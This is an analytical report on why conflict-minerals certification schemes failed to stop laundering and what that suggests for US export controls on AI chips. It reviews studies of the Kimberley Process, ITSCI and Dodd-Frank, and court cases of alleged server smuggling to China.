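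The method cost millions of dollars to develop but has never served its intended purpose, according to Global Witness. An expert involved in the matter told the group that Rwanda had repeatedly refused to apply the method and questioned its reliability. That account rests on one unnamed person, and the mining board did not comment. Global Witness calls the method broadly accepted and highly effective, but the studies it cites include work by scientists who helped develop it. A blind trial on bags of known origin would be a straightforward way to settle whether the method is reliable.

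Some companies use similar tests on their own initiative. Halcyon, a trading company in the United Arab Emirates, and SOGECOM, a Congolese exporter, cited "geo-fingerprinting" when they denied buying conflict coltan from North Kivu. But a company that commissions its own test decides which bags to sample and which results to show.

Exporters already have their coltan tested before shipment, and the laboratory results can also raise suspicion. Global Witness saw one result, from an Alex Stewart International laboratory in Rwanda, with a tantalum grade of over 41 per cent, much higher than is typical for Rwandan coltan. Better separation can also raise the grade, so the result does not by itself prove that the ore came from outside Rwanda, but it would have justified a closer look. The firm said it was unable to comment.

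Rwanda has also resisted outside investigation. In May 2025 the mining ministers of the Great Lakes states backed a commission of inquiry into smuggling from the DRC to Rwanda since 2022. Rwanda objected in a letter to the president of the UN Security Council and again at a ministers' meeting in July, according to the UN Group of Experts. The other ministers reaffirmed the decision, and the executive secretary of their regional organisation set up the commission on 3 August. A single objection could have blocked such a commission under the Kimberley Process. This one went ahead, but it still needs access to Rwandan mines and records.

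### Who pays for the tags?

Exporters largely fund ITSCI through levies on the minerals it tags. The scheme therefore earns more when officials tag more, and loses income when it suspends a large exporter. Global Witness also saw a conflict of interest because the tin association ran ITSCI while representing some of the largest buyers of the ore. ITSCI denied any conflict. In May 2026 the programme moved to a separate non-profit organisation, which addresses part of the criticism, but its income will still depend on the companies it polices as long as exporters pay by the tonne.

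Officials near the mines also had incentives to overlook where ore came from. Global Witness found that poorly paid Congolese officials tried to tag as many bags as possible, whatever their origin. Some saw this as a matter of national pride, since ore they left untagged would go to Rwanda instead. Sources also alleged that some of ITSCI's field staff took a share of the proceeds from laundering. ITSCI's local partner denied that its agents were often aware of laundering.

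ITSCI has nevertheless acted against its own financial interest. It says it has suspended six exporters and, in 2025, stopped giving tags to several mining companies that used more than one tracing scheme without proper controls. These measures contributed to an 11 per cent fall in the 3T exports it recorded from Rwanda that year. Rwanda's official 3T exports rose by 33 per cent over the same period, so trade was moving to other schemes or to none.

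### Can a suspended exporter change schemes?

ITSCI's main rival is Better Mining, a tagging scheme run by the consultancy SLR. Global Witness reports that Philbert Trading Minerals started working with Better Mining in November 2025, the same month ITSCI suspended Philbert. Two smugglers told Global Witness that they regularly sold Philbert coltan from Rubaya.

Another exporter, Space Mining, belonged to both schemes at once. ITSCI admitted the company in 2024, although ITSCI itself judged that the estimated supply from three of the exporter's four suppliers far exceeded their recorded production. Space Mining began working with Better Mining in March 2025, and ITSCI did not suspend it until October. Two traders said they had sold it Rubaya coltan between those months. Neither company replied to Global Witness.

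Better Mining denies tagging any conflict coltan and says that Global Witness has not shown that such ore entered its system. It cites its checks on new members, field monitoring, control over tags and outside audits. But it doesn't publish its members' names or the risks it finds, so outsiders cannot judge how well these controls work. ITSCI complains that it attracts more criticism because it discloses more, and much of Global Witness's evidence does come from ITSCI's incident reports. This gives schemes that want to avoid bad publicity a reason to publish less.

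When two schemes supply tags to the same mine, neither can ration them properly. If the mine can produce 10 tonnes and each scheme issues tags for 10, the operator can launder 10 tonnes of smuggled ore without either scheme noticing an excess. ITSCI decided to withhold tags from companies with several tag suppliers because of this risk. It would be simpler for the schemes to share their figures for each mine and a list of suspended exporters.

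A monopoly would not necessarily be better, because if a single scheme controls access to the market, a false or exaggerated warning can ruin an honest exporter who has no other scheme to join. In December 2018 the company that held the main concession at Rubaya left ITSCI for a rival scheme. The tin association then allegedly warned its members about security and traceability problems at the concession, and 120 tonnes of the company's minerals were blocked, according to Global Witness. The company, already short of money, was paying its miners late, and the dispute turned violent in 2019 and 2020, leaving at least five people dead. ITSCI denied abusing its incident reports or contributing to the violence.

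A shared list of suspended exporters would also have to cover their owners and addresses. ITSCI suspended Sunrise Metal Company in April 2025, and Sunrise's coltan exports stopped. At the same time, a new company, Better Off Equipment & Solutions, began exporting coltan to three of Sunrise's former customers. Both companies gave the same address in their corporate documents, and the new company started working with Better Mining that month.

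## Did certification reduce the money reaching armed groups?

Armed groups went on selling diamonds and ore through certified channels, but without the schemes they might have sold more or got better prices. Any judgement of a scheme has to separate how much of the trade it covers, how much money armed groups still make from that trade, and how much violence there is. Suppose a rebel group taxes a mine's coltan at $4 a kilogram and collects $40,000 a month on 10 tonnes. If smugglers get certification tags for all 10 tonnes, the scheme covers the mine's whole output and the rebels lose nothing. If buyers refuse the ore and the mine closes, the rebels lose the $40,000 but may rob villages to replace it.

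Most studies measure violence, because observers record battles and armed groups don't publish accounts. The evidence on money is mostly indirect.

### What does the 99.8 per cent count?

In mid-2024 the Kimberley Process claimed on its website that 99.8 per cent of the world's diamonds came from conflict-free sources. Its participants account for the same share of world production. If the claim is based on that figure, it shows only how much of the trade the scheme covers.

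The claim also roughly fits the scheme's own definition. At the time, only stones from parts of the Central African Republic counted as conflict diamonds. In 2017 the areas without export approval produced an estimated 166,000 carats, or just under 0.2 per cent of world output if that is 100 million carats a year. By this measure, the conflict-free share rose to 100 per cent when the participants lifted the last restrictions on the country in November 2024, regardless of conditions at the mines.

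The share of diamonds that count as conflict-free depends heavily on what the definition of a conflict diamond leaves out. In response to allegations of abuse by Zimbabwean security officials, the World Diamond Council said in *Recognizing the Strength of the Kimberley Process* that Zimbabwe had no conflict diamonds "by definition". If the definition included diamonds that help finance Russia's invasion of Ukraine, the conflict-free share would drop to about two-thirds. IPIS's *Real care is rare* (2019) argues that the scheme may help to whitewash stones linked to other kinds of violence, because jewellery buyers take the certificate as an assurance.

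Nor can the figure account for laundering that nobody has detected. A Central African stone with Cameroonian papers counts as conflict-free.

### Did the scheme help to end the diamond wars?

The Christian Science Monitor's *Policing 'blood' diamonds* cites experts who put blood diamonds at 15 per cent of the market at one time and less than 1 per cent by 2006. But the wars in Angola and Sierra Leone ended in 2002, before the Kimberley Process took effect in January 2003. Once UNITA stopped fighting, stones from the same Angolan fields no longer counted as conflict diamonds, whether or not they were certified. The earlier UN embargoes may also have hurt the rebels, despite smuggling.

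Binzel, Fehr and Link (2024) make the best statistical case for the scheme in *Can International Initiatives Promote Peace?* They divided Africa into 10,128 squares, each about 55 kilometres across at the equator, and identified 689 where the geology made rivers likely to carry diamonds. They used geology rather than a list of working mines because fighting can open or close mines. From 1997 to 2000, 8.6 per cent of the diamond squares saw at least one battle in an average year, compared with 3.6 per cent of the others. From 2002 to 2005, the likelihood of a battle in the diamond squares fell by 5.5 percentage points relative to the rest, and the difference lasted until the study's final year, 2013. Squares suitable for small-scale gold mining showed no such change, so the cause seems to be specific to diamonds.

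Binzel and colleagues count 2002 as the scheme's first year because the negotiating governments had asked one another to start issuing certificates early. That is defensible, but it makes the effect of the certificates hard to separate from the effect of peace in Angola and Sierra Leone. When the researchers left out those two countries, about half of the initial effect disappeared, and the rest was only weakly significant. The effect in later years was firmer, at 4.0 to 4.5 points. The DRC stayed in the sample, although its war ended in 2003.

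In another test, they compared squares within the same country in the same year and still found a fall of 4.5 points for 2002 to 2005. This removes any change that affected a whole country equally, but not the effect of peace if the fighting had been concentrated in the diamond fields. If a war causes battles in 40 per cent of a country's diamond squares and 10 per cent of its other squares, and a peace deal brings both to zero, the share of squares with battles falls by 30 points more in the diamond squares than in the others, even without certification.

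The results for 2006 to 2013 are harder to attribute to other causes, because battles became more common elsewhere in Africa but not in the diamond squares. Certificates may have made diamond fields less useful to new rebel movements. However, the data end in the year Séléka took power in the Central African Republic, so they provide little evidence about how the scheme affects rebellions that began after it was introduced. The data also measure battles, not income, and a group that holds a diamond field unopposed can earn money from it without fighting.

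Sierra Leone's legal diamond exports rose from $1.2 million during the war to $158 million in 2016, according to the Environmental Peacebuilding Association (which prints the later figure as 158,000 million, evidently an error). A 3 per cent export tax would bring the government $36,000 on the wartime exports and $4.7 million on those of 2016. Part of the tax goes to a fund for mining communities. The armed men who had controlled the trade during the war effectively disappeared.

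The Kimberley Process probably contributed to this growth in exports. A trader who wanted to sell in Antwerp now needed a certificate from some government, and he had little reason to smuggle stones out of a country with low taxes. But peace alone would have brought miners and investors back, and stones smuggled in from neighbouring countries would also raise the export figure. The extra tax revenue benefits the state, but it doesn't measure money taken from rebels, because Sierra Leone had no rebels by 2016.

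### The American law and violence in the eastern DRC

The main studies of 3T minerals concern Section 1502 of the Dodd-Frank Act, whose early effects came more from a mining ban and a boycott than from tags or audits. The act became law in July 2010. Two months later President Joseph Kabila banned small-scale mining in three eastern provinces of the DRC, and the ban lasted until March 2011. That year two coalitions of electronics companies said they had stopped buying from smelters that couldn't prove their minerals had no link to the conflict. American companies didn't file their first reports under the law until 2014.

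Parker and Vadheim (2017) explain in *Resource Cursed or Policy Cursed?* why the law could backfire. They build on the economist Mancur Olson's idea of the stationary bandit, who taxes the same people year after year and so has a reason to let them prosper. An armed group that taxes a mine has some interest in protecting the miners, but if the mine stops earning, the group has more to gain from looting. Parker and Vadheim tested this with mapped records of mines and violent incidents from 2004 to 2012, comparing areas under the ban with other parts of the eastern DRC before and after the law. They found more looting and violence against civilians. The Competitive Enterprise Institute, an American group critical of the law, puts their estimates at 291 per cent more looting and 143 per cent more violence.

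*More legislation, more violence?* (Stoop, Verpoorten and van der Windt, 2018) repeated the analysis with a larger and more representative set of mines, and added the years 2013 to 2015. It concluded that the law had also backfired in the longer run, especially near gold mines.

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, published its final required review, *Conflict Minerals*, in October 2024. Its economists followed 90 territories and cities month by month, adjusting for rainfall, mineral prices and earlier or nearby violence. They found no evidence that the disclosure rule had reduced violence, and they found that violence had become more common in affected territories with gold mines. The table lists this result with the others, including studies by Jeffrey Bloem (2023) and by Bok Baik and colleagues (2024) that GAO summarises.

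| Study | Period | Main finding |
|---|---|---|
| Parker and Vadheim | 2004–2012 | More looting and violence against civilians |
| Stoop and colleagues | 2004–2015 | More battles, looting and violence against civilians in territories with an average number of gold mines |
| Bloem | To 2016 | Probability of conflict in the DRC roughly doubled |
| Baik and colleagues | Effect from 2014 | Conflict less likely in territories with an average number of 3T mines, more likely in those with an average number of gold mines |
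| GAO | July 2004–December 2022 | No overall fall; a violent event in any month 43 to 95 per cent more likely in the average affected territory with gold mines |

Only Baik and colleagues found a clear benefit, and their choice of starting date probably explains much of the difference. Most of the other studies compare the years before and after July 2010. Baik and colleagues look for a change in 2014, when companies began to file disclosures, so their "before" period includes the ban and the boycott. For example, a territory might have violence in 10 per cent of months until 2010, 20 per cent from then until 2014, and 15 per cent afterwards. Using the same accurate counts, a study that looks for a change in 2010 would find that the law made violence worse, while one that looks for a change in 2014 could find that disclosure reduced it.

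The SEC, which wrote the disclosure rule, told GAO that the review blamed the rule for effects of the law itself, and that its statistics could not establish cause. GAO replied that companies and governments had acted in anticipation of the rule. That justifies counting from 2010 to judge the policy as a whole, but it makes the result weak evidence of how well certification worked once it was running. The SEC also criticised the conflict data, which come partly from the media and may miss events. GAO's preferred method recorded only whether any violence occurred in a territory in a given month, so better reporting would distort it less. GAO also repeated the analysis without the rise in violence after 2017, and the findings hardly changed.

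### Did armed groups earn less from 3T minerals?

At some mines and for some years, certification probably reduced the money reaching armed groups. In a 2017 cable quoted by GAO, the State Department credited tracing schemes with reducing the presence of armed groups around 3T mines. UN experts also reported that armed groups had fewer opportunities to profit as the schemes spread. In a 2020 study that matched similar areas with and without tracing, households in the traced areas reported less interference by undisciplined soldiers, though they didn't feel any safer.

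One expert told GAO that security at these mines had improved partly because mining companies with guards had taken over some of the sites, so the gains may not be due to tracing alone. They also did not last everywhere, since M23 now collects taxes at Rubaya.

Armed groups also have other income. UN experts found in 2022 that M23 was earning an average of $27,000 a month from people carrying goods across a single border post with Uganda. Other groups sell timber, kidnap people for ransom or charge for passage at roadblocks. Experts told GAO that the conflict would continue even if the groups lost all their mineral income.

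Company reports contain little information about whether money reached armed groups. In 2023, 1,017 companies filed under the rule. GAO estimates from a random sample that 62 per cent of those that investigated their supply chains couldn't tell whether their minerals came from the DRC or its neighbours. Only 15 per cent reported a conclusion on whether the minerals had benefited armed groups, and all of these said the minerals had not.

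### From coltan to gold

Most of the studies agree that violence shifted towards gold mines. The law also covers gold, but it has less effect on the gold trade. Much Congolese gold goes to jewellers in the Middle East and Asia, who don't report to the SEC. Gold is also easier to smuggle, because a courier can carry a valuable amount in a pocket, while a valuable load of coltan needs trucks. Its origin is harder to identify because it is easy to separate from the surrounding rock and melt, whereas tin, tantalum and tungsten ores leave the mine with some of that rock, which helps a laboratory identify where they came from.

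Taxes also make smuggling more tempting. GAO cites an estimate by the campaign group IMPACT that taxes, fees and transport take 12 to 19 per cent of the value of small-scale gold exported legally from the DRC, depending on the province. Uganda, one of the main smuggling routes, abolished its gold royalty in 2017. Lower Congolese charges would weaken the incentive to smuggle but would not remove armed men from the mines.

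IPIS researchers visited 829 mines between 2021 and April 2023 and found armed groups, army units or criminal networks interfering at 55 per cent of the small-scale gold sites and 35 per cent of the 3T sites. The gap doesn't prove that certification caused armed men to shift to gold, because gold would attract them anyway. But it fits the statistical studies, and it suggests that money kept from armed groups at one mine may have reached them at another.

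Displacement can also exaggerate a scheme's success. If fighters leave a coltan mine for a gold mine, an evaluator who visits only the coltan mine records a success. An evaluator who uses the gold mine as the comparison records an even larger one, because violence fell at one site and rose at the other, even though total violence did not change.

### What did lawful miners lose?

Companies that want to avoid conflict minerals can either pay for someone to check each mine or stop buying from the region. In 2011 many stopped buying, which cost them less but hurt miners who had never paid an armed group. Bloem found a 42 to 51 per cent fall in the number of workers at the 3T mines that IPIS visited between 2009 and 2017. Bloem's explanation for the rise in conflict is that some of those who lost their work may have joined armed groups because they had few other ways to earn a living.

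Parker, Foltz and Elsea (2016), in *Unintended Consequences of Sanctions for Human Rights*, studied children born before 2013 and estimated that the law had also raised the probability of infant death in villages near the targeted mines by at least 143 per cent. An increase of that size would turn a risk of 4 in 100 into nearly 10 in 100. They found suggestive evidence that deaths rose because mothers bought less health care for their babies. Like the studies of violence, this estimate covers the years of the ban and the boycott, so it is evidence against cutting off a region's trade but not against tagging bags of minerals.

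Certification can also reduce miners' incomes, though. Miners can sell legally only after officials have approved their mine, and a Congolese official told GAO that inspectors had reached only about two-thirds of the country's small-scale sites from 2017 to 2021. Miners at the remaining sites had no lawful buyer, even where no armed group was present. They could stop working or sell to a smuggler, and any discount the smuggler demanded would reduce their earnings.

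### What would have shown success?

Certification would have succeeded if armed groups' total income from minerals had fallen without a matching fall in lawful miners' earnings. To detect this, researchers would have had to record what armed groups charged at mines and roadblocks before tagging began, and then keep visiting the same places, including gold mines. If a group's monthly income from coltan fell from $100,000 to $40,000 while its income from gold rose from $50,000 to $120,000, a scheme that monitored only coltan could report a 60 per cent reduction even though the group's combined monthly income had risen by $10,000.

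Prices would have been easier to collect. If tagged coltan sells for $50 a kilogram and untagged coltan from the next hill sells for $48, smugglers can evidently get papers for about $2, so certification costs the armed group very little per kilogram. If the untagged ore sells for only $25, certification is making illicit trade much less profitable. The diggers at that mine would bear part of the loss, so the survey would also need to cover their wages.

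Tagging schemes could also have provided a fairer comparison as they expanded. Officials couldn't start tagging at every mine at once, so they could have chosen by lottery which approved sites got tags first. Researchers could then have compared armed groups' income at those sites with their income at the sites still waiting, under the same mineral prices and during the same war.

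## How have controlled AI chips been diverted despite paperwork and inspections?

AI chips already have a limited custody system. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that administers export controls, relies on what buyers and sellers state about each sale and sometimes sends officials to check that the chips are at the location listed in the paperwork. It doesn't tag chips or keep a register of them.

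### Declarations, customer checks and visits

Suppose a company in Kuala Lumpur ordered 500 servers with advanced Nvidia chips in early 2025. Whether a government official saw the order depended largely on where the servers were going. Exporters needed a licence to ship such chips to about 40 countries, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026), and Malaysia wasn't one of them. They also needed a licence for any destination if the buyer or its ultimate parent had its headquarters in China, a rule that CM Trade Law's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D5 and Macau Headquartered* (2026) dates to November 2023. To apply this rule, the exporter had to find out who owned the buyer.

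Nvidia asks buyers of its high-end servers to certify how and where they will use them and to accept inspections, according to *Nvidia ignored warning signs as Chinese chip smuggling fears rose*, a New York Times investigation carried by The Business Times. The buyer would sign a declaration naming the end user and promising that the servers would not go to China. The server maker's compliance staff might also ask for a data-centre lease. After delivery, BIS could carry out a post-shipment verification, in which officials visit to check whether the servers are there.

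Customer checks worked on an October 2023 order, if the allegations in the Justice Department's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged with Conspiring to Smuggle* are right. Tommy Shad English, who claimed to act for a company in Thailand, ordered 750 servers from a California hardware company for about $170 million. Of these, 600 contained chips that needed a licence for export to China. English certified that the servers weren't going to China, and in January 2024 he paid more than $20 million towards them. When the seller emailed him about a compliance review, he asked it to copy in his two partners. The seller noted that one partner's company was in China, and found it "odd" that nobody from the Thai company was on the email. The chipmaker then tried to verify the Thai end user but couldn't.

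The sale fell through, and so did a second order in the name of another Thai company. Prosecutors charged the three men in March 2026. If the prosecutors' account is correct, the seller became suspicious because English was careless with an email, not because of anything in his certificate.

### The rules in December 2026

BIS tightened the system on 19 November 2026 with an interim final rule, which takes effect before the public has commented on it. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), so officials would see the Kuala Lumpur order before it shipped. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for pre-approved parties. Buyers headquartered in the United States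 are exempt in the first five countries, subject to monthly reports, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

| Who receives the advanced chips | Licence needed before 19 November 2026? | Licence needed now? |
|---|---|---|
| A company in China | Yes | Yes |
| A Chinese company's subsidiary in any country | Yes | Yes |
| A local company in Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil | No | Yes |
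| An American company's data centre in one of those five | No | No, but with monthly reports |
| A data centre in any other country that rents large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies | Generally no | Yes |

The last row covers Chinese companies that rent computing power abroad instead of buying chips, which was generally legal until November. Now a supplier needs a licence if it knows a data centre will provide Chinese companies with more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", the regulators' measure of computing power. That equals about 750 Nvidia H100 or H200 chips, according to a TechCrunch calculation in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Data centres that already provide this much have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence.

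Suppliers are expected to record how a data centre checks its customers and who owns those customers. If the data centre won't provide this information, the supplier must treat the refusal as a warning sign and resolve it before shipping, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). The supplier's records now also depend on what the data centre says about its customers and what those customers say about their owners.

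Buyers could also abuse the exemption for American companies. CBS News found that some US-based companies with Chinese owners had leased or sold advanced chips to firms in Southeast Asia, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026). Exporters will therefore have to check more than whether a buyer has a US address.

Some sales to China itself are legal. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for Nvidia's H200 and similar chips. Shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half the quantity sold for use in the United States, and an independent U.S. laboratory must test the chips first. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026) adds that the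 Chinese importer must screen its own customers, including any who would use the chips remotely. The U.S. government has not approved sales of the newer Blackwell chips to China.

By December, the legal trade had stopped. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed products from the H200's generation to Chinese customers in the quarter ending 25 October, but on 17 November it told investors it was no longer shipping them, without giving a reason. About 600,000 H200 chips were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter mainland China, according to Reuters reporting in Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China despite $2.4 billion in sales*.

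These licences make smuggling harder to recognise. In 2025, an H200 in a Chinese data centre was strong evidence of smuggling. Now an investigator would have to check whether that particular chip arrived under a licence.

### Dummy servers in a warehouse

The most detailed account of a diversion is in the Justice Department's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, published in March 2026. The department doesn't name the American server maker the three men were connected with, but Super Micro Computer of California has acknowledged that the case involves two of its employees and a contractor, according to Nonpro Archive's *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China*. The men charged are Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder, board member and senior vice-president; Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang,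 a general manager in the Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, an outside broker.

Prosecutors allege that Liaw and Chang directed executives at a company in Southeast Asia to order servers as if the company would use them itself. Super Micro often assembled the servers in the United States and shipped them through its facilities in Taiwan to the buyer. A logistics firm then repacked them in unmarked boxes and sent them to China. The defendants and the buyer's executives allegedly prepared false records naming the buyer as the end user. Since the servers did reach the buyer, the papers for that delivery could have been accurate.

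The buyer purchased about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. The Justice Department alleges that at least $510 million worth went to China between late April and mid-May 2025, but it gives no figure for diversion during the rest of the two years. Some press reports treat all the servers as smuggled. The total diverted over the two years is presumably between $510 million and $2.5 billion.

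Super Micro's compliance team noticed the growing orders, put shipments on hold and began audits. According to the indictment, Liaw and Chang tried to get the holds removed. Chang allegedly arranged for a "friendly" auditor and helped produce false leases suggesting that the buyer had enough data-centre space for its servers. In August 2025 the compliance team counted 2,107 servers, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026). Prosecutors say the auditors were looking at non-working replicas of servers that had already gone to China.

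The Commerce Department planned its own inspection for December. The day before, surveillance cameras recorded Sun and another broker preparing dummies in the buyer's warehouse. They used a hair dryer to transfer serial-number stickers and labels to the dummies and their boxes. Prosecutors also allege that Sun posed as an assistant at the buyer's law firm and answered questions. The Justice Department calls this an attempt to pass the inspection and does not claim that the officials were fooled.

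The serial numbers on the stickers may all have been genuine, but an inspector who compares them with a sales list learns only that the stickers are in the warehouse. To check that the servers are there too, someone would have to open a few and look for the chips, or switch them on. The official visit also came seven months after the alleged $510 million diversion, so even a perfect inspection could only have found that the servers were gone.

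Checking the buyer's power capacity could have given an earlier warning. Engadget's *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse*, which summarises Bloomberg's reporting, identifies the buyer as OBON, a company in Bangkok. Officials said Nvidia should have noticed that OBON lacked the 100 megawatts of data-centre capacity needed for so many servers. All of Thailand had only a few hundred megawatts of AI data centres in operation.

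Nvidia replied that a start-up's growth plan in a friendly country is "an opportunity for America, not a 'red flag' to be feared", and that start-ups use servers to secure finance and data-centre space. That's a reasonable point, because a company may well order servers before its building is ready and store them in a warehouse. This is why a warehouse full of boxes didn't look suspicious.

Sun has pleaded guilty to four counts, according to a court filing made public on 9 October and cited in AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). He must provide information and testimony if prosecutors ask, and is due to be sentenced in September 2027. Constantin's *Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (2026) reports that Liaw denies the charges. Liaw is due in court in 2027, and Chang remains at large. Sun has admitted his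 own part, but his plea doesn't prove the case against the other two. Prosecutors have not charged Super Micro, which says the men deceived it. The company is under investigation in Singapore over possible false declarations, according to Mint's *What to know about Super Micro Computer*.

### Which record was false in the other cases?

In Taiwan, the alleged smugglers falsified both the buyer's declaration and the seller's customer checks. On 24 August 2026, prosecutors in Keelung charged nine people over 130 servers with Nvidia's B300 chips, 74 of which allegedly reached China. Earlier reports, including IBTimes UK's *Nvidia's Most Advanced AI Servers Reached China Despite US Export Controls*, described about 50 servers with the related GB300. One of the accused worked for Nvidia, and Super Micro staff also allegedly took part. Because Taiwan has no specific law against exporting AI chips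 to China, prosecutors relied on offences such as forgery and breach of trust.

The servers were reportedly kept in a Taiwanese data centre for a time so that they would appear to be staying in Taiwan. They then allegedly travelled through Japan and Hong Kong to mainland China. As in CNAS's Malaysian example, an inspector who visited while the servers were in the data centre would have found nothing wrong.

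In the Lui case, the export papers allegedly gave false end users and destinations. Federal agents arrested Greg Lui, the owner of Earthmade Computer in California, and he first appeared in court on 1 October 2026. Prosecutors allege that in 2023 and 2024 he and others sent more than $300 million worth of servers through Malaysia and Singapore to buyers in China, including the Chinese government. They have charged him with conspiracy to violate export controls, smuggling and conspiracy to launder money, according to Tom's Hardware's *California tech CEO arrested, faces up to 20 years in prison*. An exporter could avoid BIS review of a sale by naming a country and end user that needed no licence.

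In Operation Gatekeeper, an investigation in Texas, prosecutors say that workers at an American warehouse stripped the Nvidia markings from chips and relabelled them "SANDKYAN", a brand that doesn't exist. GZERO Media's *How China gets the AI chips it's not supposed to have* puts the value of the shipments, bound for Hong Kong and China, at $160 million. Relabelling can work even for a country that always needs a licence, because customs officers who read the label wouldn't know that the boxes contained controlled chips. The Justice Department announced the operation on 8 December 2025, the same day that President Trump said he would allow H200 sales to China (The Wire China, 2026).

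In a Tampa case, the buyer of the chips, Janford Realtor, claimed to deal in property, but prosecutors said it had never completed a property deal. Its name and address could have been correct on every form. A seller would have learned more by asking why an estate agent needed AI chips than by checking the name against a list of banned companies.

### How many chips have reached China?

Nobody has counted the smuggled chips, and the published estimates are rough. In 2025, CNAS estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. It based this estimate on reported cases and assumptions about the trade, so the range is more informative than the median.

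Bloomberg reported that companies in western China were building dozens of data centres that could house 115,000 restricted Nvidia processors. That figure reflects how many chips the companies hoped to get, not how many had arrived. By October 2026, however, US officials thought China had already smuggled in at least that many, according to Bloomberg's sources. They gave no upper limit, and their method isn't public.

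The criminal cases allow a rough comparison. Taking the $510 million from the Super Micro case, $300 million from the Lui case, $160 million from Gatekeeper and nearly $40 million from Taiwan, prosecutors have put a value of about $1 billion on the suspect shipments. The Taiwanese servers were worth about $540,000 each, while English's order in 2023 worked out at about $227,000 a server. If a typical server holds eight chips, the total would be:

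$1,010 million ÷ $540,000 × 8 ≈ 15,000 chips

$1,010 million ÷ $227,000 × 8 ≈ 36,000 chips

So the four cases cover perhaps an eighth to a third of the 115,000 chips that officials think have reached China. The calculation assumes every shipment in these cases arrived, which is unlikely, but it also leaves out any chips Super Micro's Southeast Asian buyer may have diverted in other months. If the officials are right, most of the smuggled chips arrived through channels these prosecutions don't cover.

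These estimates exclude chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. In summer 2026 a White House adviser, Michael Kratsios, said that the Chinese AI company Moonshot had used high-end Nvidia chips in Thailand, according to The Straits Times' *How the Nvidia scandal exposes Chinese access to US chips*. Adding rented chips to smuggled ones would better show how much computing power Chinese companies obtained despite the controls, but not all of it would be smuggling.

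### Who does the inspecting?

According to CNAS, BIS had one export control officer for all of Southeast Asia and Australasia in the first years of the controls. BIS may have added staff since then, but *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China* (Dennis, 2026) describes its budget as a fraction of the money in the smuggling trade.

A thorough inspection takes time. Suppose an inspector needed half an hour to unpack a server, read its serial number, switch it on and check its chips. One person would have needed more than 1,000 hours, or about six months of working days, to inspect the 2,107 units in the August 2025 audit. Walking along the rows and counting labels is much quicker, but the dummies were good enough to pass that check.

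Companies do much of the checking themselves. Nvidia's global trade compliance team has about three dozen of the company's 42,000 employees. The New York Times calculated that since 2022 Nvidia had spent more on lobbying in Washington than on expanding that team. Local salespeople at Nvidia and Super Micro, who benefit when a sale goes through, often do the in-person checks on buyers. They may lose a large order if they report a doubtful customer, and they probably won't face any consequences for accepting a plausible story.

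Nvidia could also fail to act on its own findings. It says that by summer 2025 it had put Megaspeed, a Singaporean customer suspected of diverting chips to China, on an internal list of companies it would not deal with. Yet shipping records show that more than $800 million of technology containing Nvidia chips went to Megaspeed over the next eight months. The US government added Megaspeed to its own blacklist in November 2026. Megaspeed says it is investigating internally, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has maintained that he didn't believe Megaspeed had diverted chips.

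### What does Nvidia say?

Nvidia long maintained that large-scale smuggling was barely possible. Huang said in 2025 that there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". He argued that the newest systems weighed nearly two tonnes, so nobody could carry them off in a backpack, and that smugglers would lose access to repairs and support. That spring, four Nvidia executives told Gregory Allen, then a researcher at a Washington think tank, that the company checked a customer's electricity supply, place of incorporation, backers and owners. Allen got the impression that they thought these checks made smuggling impossible.

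The weight of AI servers is a weak barrier to smuggling, since freight companies move heavier goods every day. In the Taiwanese case, one defendant texted a colleague to have the driver bring a forklift, preferably electric. Smugglers can also take servers apart. The Information, a technology publication, reported in 2025 that the Chinese company DeepSeek had trained a model on thousands of chips that were brought into China after their servers were dismantled abroad.

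The loss of support is a more serious deterrent, because a data centre with thousands of chips will need replacements and software updates. But Chinese universities and research institutes were still acquiring restricted Nvidia chips in November 2026, according to public records cited by GZERO Media. Nvidia has also suggested that buyers in China have less need to smuggle now that Huawei makes competing chips. This competition may reduce demand for smuggled chips in time, but analysts told AFP that Nvidia's chips still gave faster results.

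Nvidia also says in its defence that it follows the law. US prosecutors have not charged the company in any of these cases. Its warnings about confusing rules have some basis, since the US government has repeatedly changed which chips and countries it restricts.

Huang no longer denies that smuggling happens. "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it," he told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026, and he blamed a complicated supply chain. A few days earlier, Nvidia had announced it would appoint a chief compliance officer and require buyers outside the United States to run software that reports their servers' locations. It has also told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping servers with its chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia, which affects lawful buyers in those countries as well as smugglers.

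## Which of these failures would carry over to AI chips?

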